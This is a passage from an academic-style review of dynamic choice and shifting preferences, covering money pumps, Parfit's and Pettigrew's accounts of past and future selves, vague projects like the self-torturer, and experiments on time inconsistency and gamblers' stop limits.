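who would choose 3, 2 and 1 from a total of 6 and never revise the plan. Yet the single trader still took a third of a unit from her when she was naive. Selden and Wei acknowledge that consumers who meet their condition remain vulnerable to carefully chosen trades outside a market. The stepping agent doesn't meet it at all, since naive choice takes it to 4 and sophisticated choice keeps it at 0.

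### From exploitation to irrationality

Rabinowicz separates two claims that the traditional argument treats as one: that people with cyclic preferences are exploitable, and that being exploitable proves them irrational. His money pump with a persistent dean supports the first claim, but he doubts the second. He thinks we should ask whether an attitude is well grounded as well as what the agent loses by holding it.

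Preferences can form a cycle even when each one is sensible. Suppose a person compares a hundred houses in a hundred respects and prefers whichever house is better in most of them. The second house might beat the first in 99 respects, the third might beat the second in 99, and so on up to the hundredth. The first might also beat the hundredth in 99, which would complete the cycle.

Rabinowicz's main analogy concerns beliefs, and it fits shifting preferences even better. Suppose a man is 80 per cent confident that a claim is true. He knows that somebody will brainwash him tonight, and that tomorrow he will be only 20 per cent confident, whatever the evidence. Today a bookmaker sells him a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, for $80. Tomorrow the bookmaker buys it back for $20. Each price is fair by the man's beliefs at the time, but he is certain to lose $60. If he foresees the second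 trade, he will refuse the first, but Rabinowicz reports that a persistent bookmaker can profit from people in his position even when they foresee it.

The man's present beliefs may be exactly what his evidence supports, even though he can be exploited. He would be foolish to lower his confidence today just to match what he will think after the brainwashing. The same can hold for tastes. If a woman knows that a medicine she needs will give her a craving next week, a seller may be able to profit from the conflict between her present and future preferences. She has no reason to start craving early, although that would remove the conflict.

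Even defenders of money-pump arguments do not treat a successful pump as complete proof of irrationality. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether vulnerability to their upfront pump establishes irrationality. Elga and Gustafsson note that one would also have to show that some suitable alternative preferences are immune, since a vulnerability that nobody could avoid would hardly be a fault. The stepping agent has such alternatives, since keeping any one of its five rankings throughout would protect it, but neither the argument nor Hammond's theorem determines which one it should keep.

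Being safe from money pumps also doesn't imply being consistent. Economists proved in 2001 that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps, even if the agent must also take full advantage of its opportunities. Further conditions are needed to ensure that choices fit a single ordering and satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle, under which outcomes shared by two options don't affect the choice between them.

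Suppose the job candidate keeps his cyclic preferences but never pays to keep or recover a job he has already held. In the upfront pump he declines to pay $20 for A and then takes B, and in the original story he refuses the final exchange. The dean therefore cannot bring him back to his starting point with less money. He may still finish with a job he likes less than the one he was first offered. In the upfront pump, for example, he loses no money but ends with B when he could have kept A.

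## Which standpoint should judge the sequence

The job candidate who ends with B when he could have kept A has done badly by the only ranking he ever had. Whether the stepping agent has done badly depends on which of its standpoints we judge from, since position 4 is the worst outcome in the first row of its table and the best in the last. Philosophers have defended the standpoint of the self who sets out, the self who lives with the result, all the selves together, and whichever self is choosing now.

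### The self who sets out

Only the initial self chooses while every outcome is still open, and McClennen's case for resolute choice already relied on its ranking. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a case in which many readers will side with the initial self. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever wants to revoke it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

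Parfit thinks the wife might well feel unable to agree. Normally, a person who received a promise can release the one who made it, unless something clouds his judgement, as when a smoker makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes and then begs for one. But Parfit stipulates that the husband is thinking clearly. If the wife still feels bound, it is because she made her promise to the young man, and she sees the man who now wants to release her as only his later self.

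This way of thinking fits Parfit's view of personal identity. He compares a person to a nation. Whether England survived the Norman Conquest depends on how far its people and political system carried on, and once we know that, there is nothing more to learn. In Parfit's view, a person's survival consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. After a marked change of character or conviction, it can be natural to speak of a new self. The four steps in the stepping example might together amount to such a change, even if no single step does.

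However, the same view weakens the young man's claim. If the older man is in effect someone else, the young man has given away an inheritance he would never have received. Parfit notes that a person can promise to help someone else's later selves, but if he tries to commit his own, we can plausibly reply that he can bind only his present self. The young man's claim requires him to be distant enough from the older man for the wife's promise to remain binding, yet close enough to have a right to decide what the older man may keep.

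The example is also more persuasive because we sympathise with the socialist. Suppose a young cynic expected to become generous and made sure he could never give his land away. If coming first gave a self authority, the cynic would have as much authority as the socialist. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) offers a less one-sided modern case. Fernando's pension scheme will donate 10 per cent of his pension payments to effective charities if he makes a binding choice now. He would like that, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay an extra £50 this month for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. The trip is a bargain by his present tastes, because he would love the rides today, but he will probably not enjoy them at ninety.

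Which self comes first in the stepping example is also partly arbitrary. If the agent had arrived at position 0 from position −1, its earlier self would have wanted it to stop at 0 and would have given ending at 1 a value of 10 − 12 = −2. The self at 0, which favors stopping at 1, would then be one of the later selves that went too far.

### The self who lives with the result

Erik's case suggests judging from the standpoint of the self who will have to live with the outcome. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Michael Bratman gives this self a more limited role, as a check on departures from a plan. He imagines someone who enjoys wine at dinner but wants to work afterwards. She prefers one glass to two as a general rule, and has adopted a policy of stopping at one. During dinner, she briefly prefers to have a second glass just this once.

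Bratman accepts that a policy should normally give way to a present preference for something else, and that following it regardless would be "policy worship". But the diner knows that she will regret the second glass if she drinks it and be glad if she refuses it. People who plan ahead normally identify with how they will see things later, so this knowledge can deprive her present preference of its usual authority. This reasoning doesn't require a bargain with an earlier self, and it also explains why a person may abandon a plan she would later regret keeping.

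The test works for the diner because her original preference returns after dinner, but the stepping agent's original preference never returns. The agent always prefers its present position to the ones behind it, so it regrets no move, whereas if it stopped at 1 it would keep wishing it had moved. The no-regret condition therefore never gives the agent a reason to stop. The condition wouldn't support the Russian's wife either, since her husband will be content to have his land back.

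The deeper difficulty is that a choice can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no risk. She would much rather wait. Yet if she doesn't, she will probably come to love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for the healthy one she might have had. Her later gladness would be sincere, but it is a poor reason not to wait. Pettigrew finds the same problem in judging nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them, by whether people approve of them afterwards. People may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

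Asking what her later self will think cannot help an agent decide if she will regret whatever she chooses. Cheragh could write the novel she has been planning for five years, but writing it would raise her literary standards, and she would then think the book wasn't worth the effort. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had written it.

### All the selves together

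Pettigrew himself spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He proposes to treat such a decision as one made for a group, whose members are the person's past, present and possible future selves. If someone decides for a group, the other members can't object when she relies on her own well-informed beliefs, because everyone wants those to be accurate. But they can object if she consults only her own values. She should therefore use a weighted average:

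U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s).

Here s is a complete course of events, including how her values develop, and Uᵢ(s) is the value that her self at time i places on it. The weights αᵢ add up to 1. If she is unsure which course of events an option will lead to, she takes the expected value of U.

Pettigrew illustrates this with Aneri, who can join the police or work in conservation. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to care more about conformity and value that job at 10. If she works in conservation, her values will not change. Suppose her present self has weight α, her future self has weight 1 − α, and her past selves have none. The police job is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α) and the conservation job 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

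The stepping example has five possible selves, one at each position. The next table adds up their values in two ways, both times with equal weights.

| Agent ends at | Sum over all five selves | Sum over the selves who come to exist | Average over those selves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −140 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −70 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −20 | −12 | −3 |
| 4 | −40 | −40 | −8 |

The sum over all five selves is highest for stopping at 3, because the selves at 3 and 4 strongly dislike the low positions. The self at 4, for instance, contributes −68 to the total for staying at 0, even though that self never exists if the agent stays there. If we count only the selves who come to exist, stopping at 1 is best. Pettigrew's formula gives the same answer, since it averages over the selves that exist in each course of events.

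Leaving out selves who never exist seems right, but it means the agent's choice also determines whose values count. Suppose the self at position 1 valued every outcome 3 units less than in the table. Its preferences would not change. The sum over all five selves would fall by 3 for every outcome, so stopping at 3 would still have the highest total. But if we count only the selves who come to exist, the total for stopping at 1 would fall to −1, and the agent should stay at 0. Comparing different groups of selves therefore requires a common zero point as well as a common unit.

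Neither is easy to find. Pettigrew compares the task to averaging the Earth's temperature, which can't be done by mixing Celsius readings from one hemisphere with Fahrenheit readings from the other. He holds that strength of desire is real, and that we can usually measure it by the risks a person will take. At position 0, the agent's best outcome is ending at 1 and its worst is ending at 4. It is indifferent between staying at 0 and a gamble that gives it the best outcome with probability 14/15 and the worst otherwise. We can use gambles like this to work out the proportions within a row, but not to tell whether the 30 units between the best and worst outcomes in the first row represent more or less desire than the 68 units in the last.

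One familiar remedy gives each self a score of 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. In the stepping example, this changes both answers. Stopping at 2 has the highest sum over all five selves, 4.23 against 4.08 for stopping at 3. Staying at 0 has the highest average over the selves who come to exist, 0.933 against 0.929 for stopping at 1. Pettigrew rejects this rule along with the other standard proposals for comparing different people's values. His own solution matches an interval on one self's scale with an interval on another's. Without a match of this kind, the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

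The weight given to each self matters as much as the units, especially the weight given to past selves. If the stepping agent ignores its past selves, at position 1 it compares stopping, worth 0, with ending at 2, which is worth 2 to its present self and 0 to its next one. The average is 1, so it moves on. The same calculation applies at 2 and 3, so the agent walks to position 4 even though it consults its future selves at every step. It stops at 1 only if the self at position 0 still has more than about 37 per cent of the weight of each other self.

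Yet sometimes it seems wrong to give past selves much weight. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, but she has lost all interest in that and now plans to study physics. If friends invited her to join a band, it would be strange for her to accept because she has wanted to be a musician for years and a physicist for only weeks. If she may disregard her former ambition, we need a reason why the stepping agent may not disregard its caution at position 0.

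Pettigrew also acknowledges that his aggregate ranking can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes, and recommends a description that includes everything any of the selves will care about. He proves that the problem does not arise if the person is certain how her values will develop and receives no new evidence. The stepping agent meets both conditions, so its difficulties come only from units, zero points and weights.

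### Only the self who is choosing

Blandine's answer to her friends would be simple if her present values were the only ones that counted. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden defends a general view of this kind, arguing that for judging rationality, the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different from the relation between two people. He builds on two principles, which Lenman quotes in *Reasons without Humans*: every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and a person should treat her beliefs about her own attitudes at other times exactly as she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

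Hedden's case for this relies partly on puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys the stepping agent just after it has planned to stop at 1, and puts two exact copies at position 1. Philosophers disagree over whether either copy is the original agent. But the copies have the same memories, wants and options, and it would be odd to have to settle that dispute before saying what they should do. Hedden also assumes a moderate form of the view that what is rational for someone depends on her own perspective, so a fact about identity that makes no difference to her perspective would not affect what is rational for her.

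On this view, the verdicts in the rows of the stepping table conflict like those of two neighbours, one of whom finds a purchase extravagant and the other modest. The disagreement does not make either neighbour irrational. The agent at 1 may treat its earlier verdict as advice, which is useful if the adviser knew more, but the self at 0 had no information that the self at 1 lacks.

The view still allows some criticism of the naive walk. At position 0 the agent could have foreseen where its later selves would go, and by its own ranking at the time, its first step exchanged an outcome worth 0 for one worth −28. The steps from 1 and 2 were mistakes for the same reason, since they led to a result worth −12 to the self at 1 and −2 to the self at 2. Only the last step was faultless. Under sophisticated choice, each self correctly predicts what the later ones will do and makes the best choice it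 can given that, so the agent stays at 0.

But then no self is to blame for missing the 2 the agent could have had by stopping at 1, and many people will think something has gone wrong. Doody gives a simpler example in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*. You trade a banana for an apple and then trade back, and end up worse off. Your behaviour seems irrational, though it isn't obvious that you violated any requirement that applies at a single time. A defender of Hedden can reply that two people who made the same trades in turn would also waste their resources without either being irrational. This reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a judgement about single agents that most of us find natural.

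In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) suggests how the present self could have a reason of its own to care about the sequence. He returns to temptation with the example of someone who resolves in the morning to have one drink at a party, knowing that she will want more when she is there. If she keeps her resolution, she acts against what she judges best at the time, and if she breaks it, she loses the continuity of her plan. Either way, she does not clearly govern her own life over time. Tying herself down as Ulysses did would not help, because it would control her behaviour by preventing her from governing herself when the temptation comes.

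Bratman's solution is that she may already value governing herself over time, and still value it at the party. If she cares about this enough, that concern and her resolution together change what she favours, all things considered, and she stops at one drink without acting against her own standpoint. He distinguishes this concern from a mere liking for tidiness, because governing one's own life is worth wanting. His solution does not require a bargain between her earlier and later selves, which he thinks is impossible because the earlier self is no longer there to respond if the later one cheats.

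The stepping agent at position 1 would therefore stop if it cared enough about governing itself over time, though Bratman accepts that other concerns may outweigh this one. Thoma similarly argues that the core requirements of decision theory apply only to agents who want stable dispositions to choose. On either account, an agent at position 1 that lacks the relevant desire makes no mistake by moving on.

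### Judging the project as a whole

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Warren Quinn, 1990) describes a case in which the different standpoints agree. Whether his device is at setting 0 or setting 1000, the self-torturer would rather be poor and free of pain than rich and in agony. The result is therefore worse than the starting point by his initial preferences, his final preferences and any average of the two, yet he prefers each step as he takes it. His difficulty is whether to judge the steps one at a time or together.

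Bratman's no-regret condition helps here, since the self-torturer knows that he will regret continuing to the end. According to White (2017), the most common solution is for him to adopt a reasonable plan about when to stop and keep to it. White considers this incomplete because its defenders still have to explain which plans are reasonable, and why the self-torturer shouldn't revise his plan by one setting if he reaches the stopping point and still prefers the next.

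Orthodox theorists deny that the self-torturer should prefer every step. If the steps together do more harm than good, they argue, at least one of them must do so by itself. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes a thought experiment that Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy used to support this argument. The self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time. That would be evidence that the second setting is slightly more painful, and at some point he should judge that the extra pain is not worth the money.

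Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle returns in cases without hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette a person smokes has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing cancer. Ten cigarettes then carry a risk of about 0.1 per cent, and 20,000 a risk of about 86 per cent. If she enjoys each one equally and her preferences are stable, she faces an identical choice every time, so orthodox theory appears to allow her only to smoke always or never. But it seems perfectly reasonable to smoke a few and then quit.

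They also object that the orthodox solution would make people refuse good one-off offers. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain as bad as the pain at a setting by which the self-torturer should have stopped. If experimenters offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make his back imperceptibly worse, surely he may accept. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a good theory must allow someone to turn the dial in any isolated choice, yet require him to stop before the end when he faces the whole series.

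Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a good book. The book takes many hours of work, but no particular hour is essential, and the writer would often rather be doing something else. If she always did what she preferred at the time, she would never write the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web. One more second will never prevent her from finishing, but she has to stop in time. It is enough that she is permitted, at each moment, to do something other than what would be best just then, and that she does so often enough to finish the memo. She doesn't have to plan exactly when to stop. The self-torturer can likewise stop at any of a range of settings for the sake of a life without severe pain.

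Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, suspects that the puzzle about vague projects is the paradox of the heap in another form. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing all of them does. If vague projects merely repeat that paradox, they give us no reason to revise the theory of choice. Elson argues that the case for revision fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

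The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on dynamic choice, takes a different approach to the loop in the self-torturer's preferences. In her 2023 work, whether a choice is rational depends on a person's appraisals of outcomes as well as his preferences between them. The self-torturer can find some settings acceptable and others unacceptable, even though he prefers each setting to the one before. This gives him a reason to avoid the top of the dial that he can't get from comparing neighbouring settings.

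Both proposals work only if the agent's verdict on the whole sequence lasts until the agent has to act on it. The self-torturer's verdict lasts because Tenenbaum and Raffman assume that his preferences are stable. But the stepping agent's appraisals may shift along with its preferences. Suppose it finds an outcome unacceptable when the outcome's value is below −10.

| Agent stands at | Outcomes it finds unacceptable |
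|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 |
| 4 | 0, 1 and 2 |

At position 0, the agent's project is to end no further than 2. At position 1, its project is only to avoid 4, so it can move to 2. At position 2, it finds every remaining outcome acceptable and only position 0 unacceptable. The agent ends at 4, even though it can say at each position that it is keeping its project.

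Andreou's entry sets such agents aside. It concerns people who keep some large-scale concerns through all their choices, and it allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone too fragmented to have such concerns. Some agents fall between these two kinds. If the stepping agent's preferences shifted but its appraisals stayed as they were at position 0, it would have to stop by position 2, but it would not have to stop at 1.

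An appraisal that changes late can also be enough to stop the agent. If the agent at each position judged acceptability from one position back, it would continue to 4, because the final step would look acceptable from position 2. If it judged from two positions back, it would stop at 2, because going on to 3 would be worth −12 by the standard it still held.

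## What experiments and commitment contracts show

The stepping agent's rankings come from a formula, so we can calculate where they conflict. Researchers have to infer people's rankings from their choices and their answers to questions. They want to know whether a person's preferences change with her context, whether she sees the change coming, and whether she keeps to her plan when it arrives. Their results can show how common naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers are, but not which kind chooses as it should.

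### Telling a reversal from news

People's actions don't show the plans they abandoned, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) point out in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*. If Alice means to save next week and then spends the money, her bank statement shows only the spending. Experimenters therefore ask people to choose from the same options twice, once in advance and once when the time comes. Each choice usually has some chance of determining what they get, so they have a reason to answer honestly both times. Researchers have used this method to study work schedules, film rentals, financial plans and food, and Badger and colleagues (2007) applied it to opioid use.

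In Read and van Leeuwen's classic snack experiment, about half of the office workers chose a healthy snack when asked a week ahead. When the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again on the day, only about 20 per cent did. Yet Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that people with consistent preferences could have produced these figures.

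Suppose one person in five will feel so full on the day that she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units, while everyone else prefers the unhealthy one by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel should choose the healthy snack, since 0.2 × 5 = 1 is more than 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If 38 per cent of people don't know in advance and the rest do, about half choose the healthy snack a week ahead, made up of the 38 per cent and a fifth of the other 62 per cent. On the day, only the 20 per cent who feel full choose it, so about 30 per cent of people switch, all from healthy to unhealthy. They switch only because they have learned how hungry they are, like the driver who turns round on hearing that snow has closed the pass.

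This story may be unlikely, but the percentages don't rule it out. Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result for options that lie along a line, such as amounts of work, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If a researcher knows both her full advance ranking and how often she has each ranking later, the data rule out consistent expected-utility preferences only if she prefers some option x to another option y in advance but always prefers y to x later. They know of no such study whose data meet that condition.

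The stepping agent would meet it, because at position 0 it prefers stopping at 1 to going on to 2, and at position 1 it always prefers the opposite. But suppose it stopped at 1 on one walk in ten. An observer could assume that stopping was better by 20 on those walks, perhaps because of bad weather ahead, and that going on was better by 2 on the others. Stopping would then have the higher expected value in advance, since 0.1 × 20 = 2 and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The plan and all the later choices would fit one consistent set of preferences. An observer can infer from choices which option the agent prefers on each occasion but not by how much, so a few exceptions can outweigh any number of reversals.

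Estimates of how far people favour the present are also sensitive to what the researcher assumes they learned. Strack and Taubinsky imagine someone who has to divide a task between two dates. In advance she plans to do half on each, but on the first date she does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Let β be the weight she gives to later effort relative to present effort, so that a β below 1 means she favours the present. If doing a share x of the task costs her an amount proportional to x^γ, the same data give these estimates of β:

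| What she learns between the plan and the choice | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the work is on the first date | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard it will be on the second date | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Both, if the difficulty varies independently and alike on the two dates | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Under other assumptions about how difficulty on one date predicts difficulty on the next, the estimates range from 0.15 to 8.17. Researchers have typically made the assumption in the last row. Strack and Taubinsky find that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 fits the data from a well-known effort experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, even after they leave out the most extreme fifth of the individual estimates.

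A researcher can do better by asking people to state prices in something whose value to them stays the same. Suppose that a week ahead a woman would give up $1 of later income to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack four times in five, and $5 for the healthy one otherwise. The healthy snack is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to her on average, whereas a consistent person's average would still be $1. Because this method measures how strong her preferences are, rare occasions when she strongly prefers the healthy snack can no longer explain every switch to the unhealthy one. The method assumes that a dollar received later is worth the same to her whether she is hungry or full. Strack and Taubinsky think that Augenblick and Rabin (2019) came close to this method by asking people how much work they would do for a payment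 due later.

Passing shocks, such as hunger or news, may cause many of the reversals. If stable impatience caused them, the same people should change their minds each time, but this happens only to a small extent. In a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2019), people's tendency to switch to unhealthy food on one occasion had a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.33 with their tendency on another. Stable differences between people therefore explain between 4 and 11 per cent of the variation. Careless answers would also lower the correlation, so hunger and news need not account for all the remaining variation.

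### Impatience at one date and inconsistency across dates

Many experiments on discounting ask people to choose at only one date. Someone might take $100 today over $104 next week, but prefer $104 in five weeks to $100 in four. It is tempting to conclude that in four weeks' time she will change her mind and take the $100. In *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015), the economist Yoram Halevy shows that this conclusion needs a further assumption. He separates three properties:

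- *Stationarity:* at any one date, her ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the time between them, not on how far off they are.
- *Time invariance:* she judges payments in the same way at every date, provided they are equally far away.
- *Time consistency:* her ranking of two payments with fixed dates stays the same as those dates approach. This is dynamic consistency applied to dated payments.

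Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a woman is indifferent today between $100 now and $104 in a week. If her preferences are stationary, she is also indifferent today between $100 in four weeks and $104 in five. If they are also time invariant, in four weeks she will be indifferent between $100 then and $104 a week later. She is therefore indifferent between these last two payments on both dates, as time consistency requires.

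If a person's preferences are not time-invariant, her impatience at one date is weak evidence of what she will do at another. Strotz's champagne drinker gives his birthday extra weight whenever he considers it, so he is time-consistent but not stationary. A student who runs out of money in week four may have been stationary in week zero, yet he will reverse his ranking, and questions asked only in week zero will not reveal the reversal.

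Halevy tested all three properties on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He ran the experiment in their weekly tutorials so they didn't have to make a special trip to collect a later payment. In week zero, the students stated how much they would need to be paid to delay $100 by a week, both when it was due immediately and when it was due in four weeks. In week four, they answered again about $100 due immediately. A coin toss determined whether the earlier or the later answer about week four would count.

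Some students might have repeated their first answer just to reduce the risk from the coin toss, which would have made them look consistent. Halevy therefore ran a second version with a five-week gap. In this version, students didn't know they would choose again, and only their later answers counted for the second payment. The table shows the percentage of students with each combination of properties.

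| Properties satisfied | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 35 | 37 |
| Time consistency only | 13 | 5 |
| Stationarity only | 21 | 20 |
| Time invariance only | 10 | 10 |
| None | 21 | 27 |

By this count, 48 per cent of students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second version were time-consistent. If a difference of $1, or one line on the list of payments, does not count as a change, the figures rise to 60 and 56 per cent. The usual test, which relies on a single set of questions, would have misclassified many students. In the main experiment, 25 of the 61 inconsistent students were stationary and would have passed it, while the 15 students who were consistent but not stationary would have failed.

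The usual explanation of reversals, a constant preference for immediate rewards, fitted only 3 of the 117 students exactly. Among the inconsistent students, 37 of 61 became less patient when the payment was immediate, which is not significantly more than half. Halevy thinks a shortage of cash explains some of the changes. In the main experiment, 25 students always took the immediate $100 on at least one of the two lists that offered it, and only 4 of them gave the same answers on both. Such a student may have faced an unexpected bill, in which case his answers changed because he had new information, not because his ranking shifted in the sense this report examines.

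The figure for consistent students is uncertain too. Halevy notes that a student might choose the same way again because he remembers his first answer. He would count as consistent, but he would be closer to McClennen's resolute chooser than to someone whose preferences had never changed.

### Naive, resolute or sophisticated?

Choices under risk let researchers study reversals without waiting weeks. Many people would rather have £30 for certain than an 80 per cent chance of £50, yet prefer a 20 per cent chance of £50 to a 25 per cent chance of £30. Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, studied such preferences using a decision tree much like the one McClennen took from Kahneman and Tversky. A person who enters the lottery has a 25 per cent chance of reaching the choice between the sure £30 and the gamble on £50. Declining the lottery pays £1 more in every case than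 entering and taking the £30.

As in McClennen's example, a resolute chooser enters and gambles, and a sophisticated one declines to enter. A naive one enters intending to gamble but then takes the £30.

However, people often choose carelessly, and Hey and Lotito note that they give different answers 25 to 35 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. Hey and Lotito therefore also asked their subjects, 50 students at the University of York, to bid for the chance to play each tree. The highest bidder in a group of five paid the second-highest bid, so it was best to bid exactly what the tree seemed worth. A naive chooser should bid as much as a resolute one, because both expect to gamble, and a sophisticated chooser should bid less. The bids therefore give evidence about what subjects expected to do, and subjects did not have to announce a plan that they might then feel obliged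 to follow.

Each student faced twelve trees, which gave 24 observations: twelve bids and twelve sets of decisions. Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each type to these data. They allowed for errors and preferences that weight probabilities unevenly.

| Best-fitting type | All 50 students | The 28 whose preferences clearly departed from expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 25 | 15 |
| Resolute | 20 | 12 |
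| Sophisticated | 5 | 1 |

The last column matters more, because the preferences of someone who maximises expected utility do not reverse in these trees, so the three types would act alike. The classification of individual students is uncertain. For one student, one version of the model gave probabilities of 63 per cent naive, 31 per cent sophisticated and 6 per cent resolute.

Hey and Lotito had not expected so many resolute choosers. They suggest that the students had time to work out a strategy, because they spent 15 minutes on each set of four trees and could practise as often as they liked. People who face a choice without rehearsal may do worse. The results also do not show that the resolute students overcame a contrary wish at the second choice. A student who still counted the risk she had run, as Machina's agent does, would act the same way without effort of will.

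A later experiment, reported in *Dynamic decision making* (Hey and Panaccione, 2011), found a different mix. Subjects divided a sum of money twice, with a random event in between. Most were resolute, a significant minority were sophisticated, and few were naive or myopic. Resolute choosers are common in both experiments, but the share of naive ones evidently depends on the task or the method of classification. *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues) extends the approach to random events with unknown odds and adds a separate category for people who maximise expected utility.

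### Do past risks affect the next choice?

An experimenter can test the principles behind the types instead of sorting people into them. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) did this in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* for preferences like those over the £30 and the £50. A person with such preferences must violate at least one of four principles: separability, the reduction of compound lotteries, frame independence and timing independence. Frame independence concerns how the experimenter presents the problem. Timing independence requires a person to choose the same option whether she commits before an earlier risk is resolved or decides afterwards. Different groups of subjects faced different versions of the problem for real money, and only timing independence failed.

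Raiffa had asked about the same thing with his announcement at 8.55 and his choice at 9.05. We would expect this result from naive or sophisticated choosers, whose later choices depend only on what lies ahead. A resolute chooser would satisfy timing independence and violate separability. The result seems to conflict with the 20 resolute students at York, but a comparison of group averages can miss a sizeable minority. Not every test finds the same failure. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, a later experiment in which each subject faced several versions, reports violations of reduction that depend on the size of the probabilities.

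Separability deserved a harder test, since Machina's whole approach depends on people violating it. In *Are Bygones Bygones?* (Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer, 2010), every subject who reached the final choice could take £8 or an 80 per cent chance of £14. One group made this choice immediately. The other two groups first had to survive a risk by picking from eight squares on a screen:

- Subjects in one group picked a single square, knowing that six of the eight would end the task with nothing.
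- Subjects in the other group picked six squares one after another, knowing that one of the eight would end it.

The chance of surviving was 25 per cent in both groups. Machina's theory implies that survivors who still take the earlier risk into account will compare a 20 per cent chance of £14 with a 25 per cent chance of £8. If they have the common preferences, they will gamble more often than people who never faced the squares. Psychological research on mood suggests they will gamble less often, because someone who has just been lucky may feel that she should not take another risk, especially after six narrow escapes. Each subject made only one choice for real money, so nothing else in the experiment could affect it.

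The experiment found no evidence that the past risk mattered in either direction. Two opposite effects could have cancelled out, but the group with six picks makes this less likely, because the mood effect should have been stronger there while Machina's effect stayed the same. The finding counts against the idea that most people naturally let past risks affect their later choices. It is weaker evidence about the stepping agent or the addict, whose preferences depend on their own past actions, because the subjects had only been lucky and had neither gained nor lost any money by the time they chose.

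### Gamblers who plan to stop

People seem to react to their own wins and losses. In a two-round experiment by Barkan and Busemeyer (2003), participants planned to bet more after a loss than after a gain. In two other experiments, participants planned the opposite. In all three, once participants had seen the result, they took more risk after a loss than after a gain. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) review these experiments in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* and point out that the designs either forced everyone to gamble in the first round or did not hold people to their plans. They therefore collected new evidence from a brokerage and from experiments with 2,621 participants.

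The brokerage required its 187,521 traders to set a gain limit and a loss limit at which each new position would close automatically. Traders could later change the limits or close the position themselves. When opening positions, 46 per cent of traders usually set a smaller loss limit than gain limit, 32 per cent usually did the reverse, and the rest kept the default of equal limits. After losses, traders most often moved the loss limit further away, and after gains they most often sold before reaching the gain limit. Allowing for borrowed money, the gain limit in the median position was 3.9 percentage points larger than the loss limit when the position opened, but the loss limit was 5.5 points larger by the time it closed.

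These reversals could be partly reasonable, because price changes can reflect new information. The traders held the median position for only 3.6 hours, which leaves little time for economic news, but some may have misjudged the market or thought they had learned something from the price.

Heimer and colleagues removed this possibility in the laboratory by offering 50-cent bets with a fair chance of doubling the money. They recruited 295 people online for the main experiment and divided them into three groups. One group could make a single bet. Another started with $13 and could make up to 26 bets, stopping whenever they liked. The third group had the same 26 bets but first had to set a gain and a loss at which the computer would stop them for good.

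In the group with binding limits, 94 of 99 people accepted the first bet. Of these, 84 per cent set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, and on average they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. People without limits did the opposite, and were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it. New information cannot explain the difference, because the result of one bet gave no information about the next, and the plans in the group with limits already covered both results.

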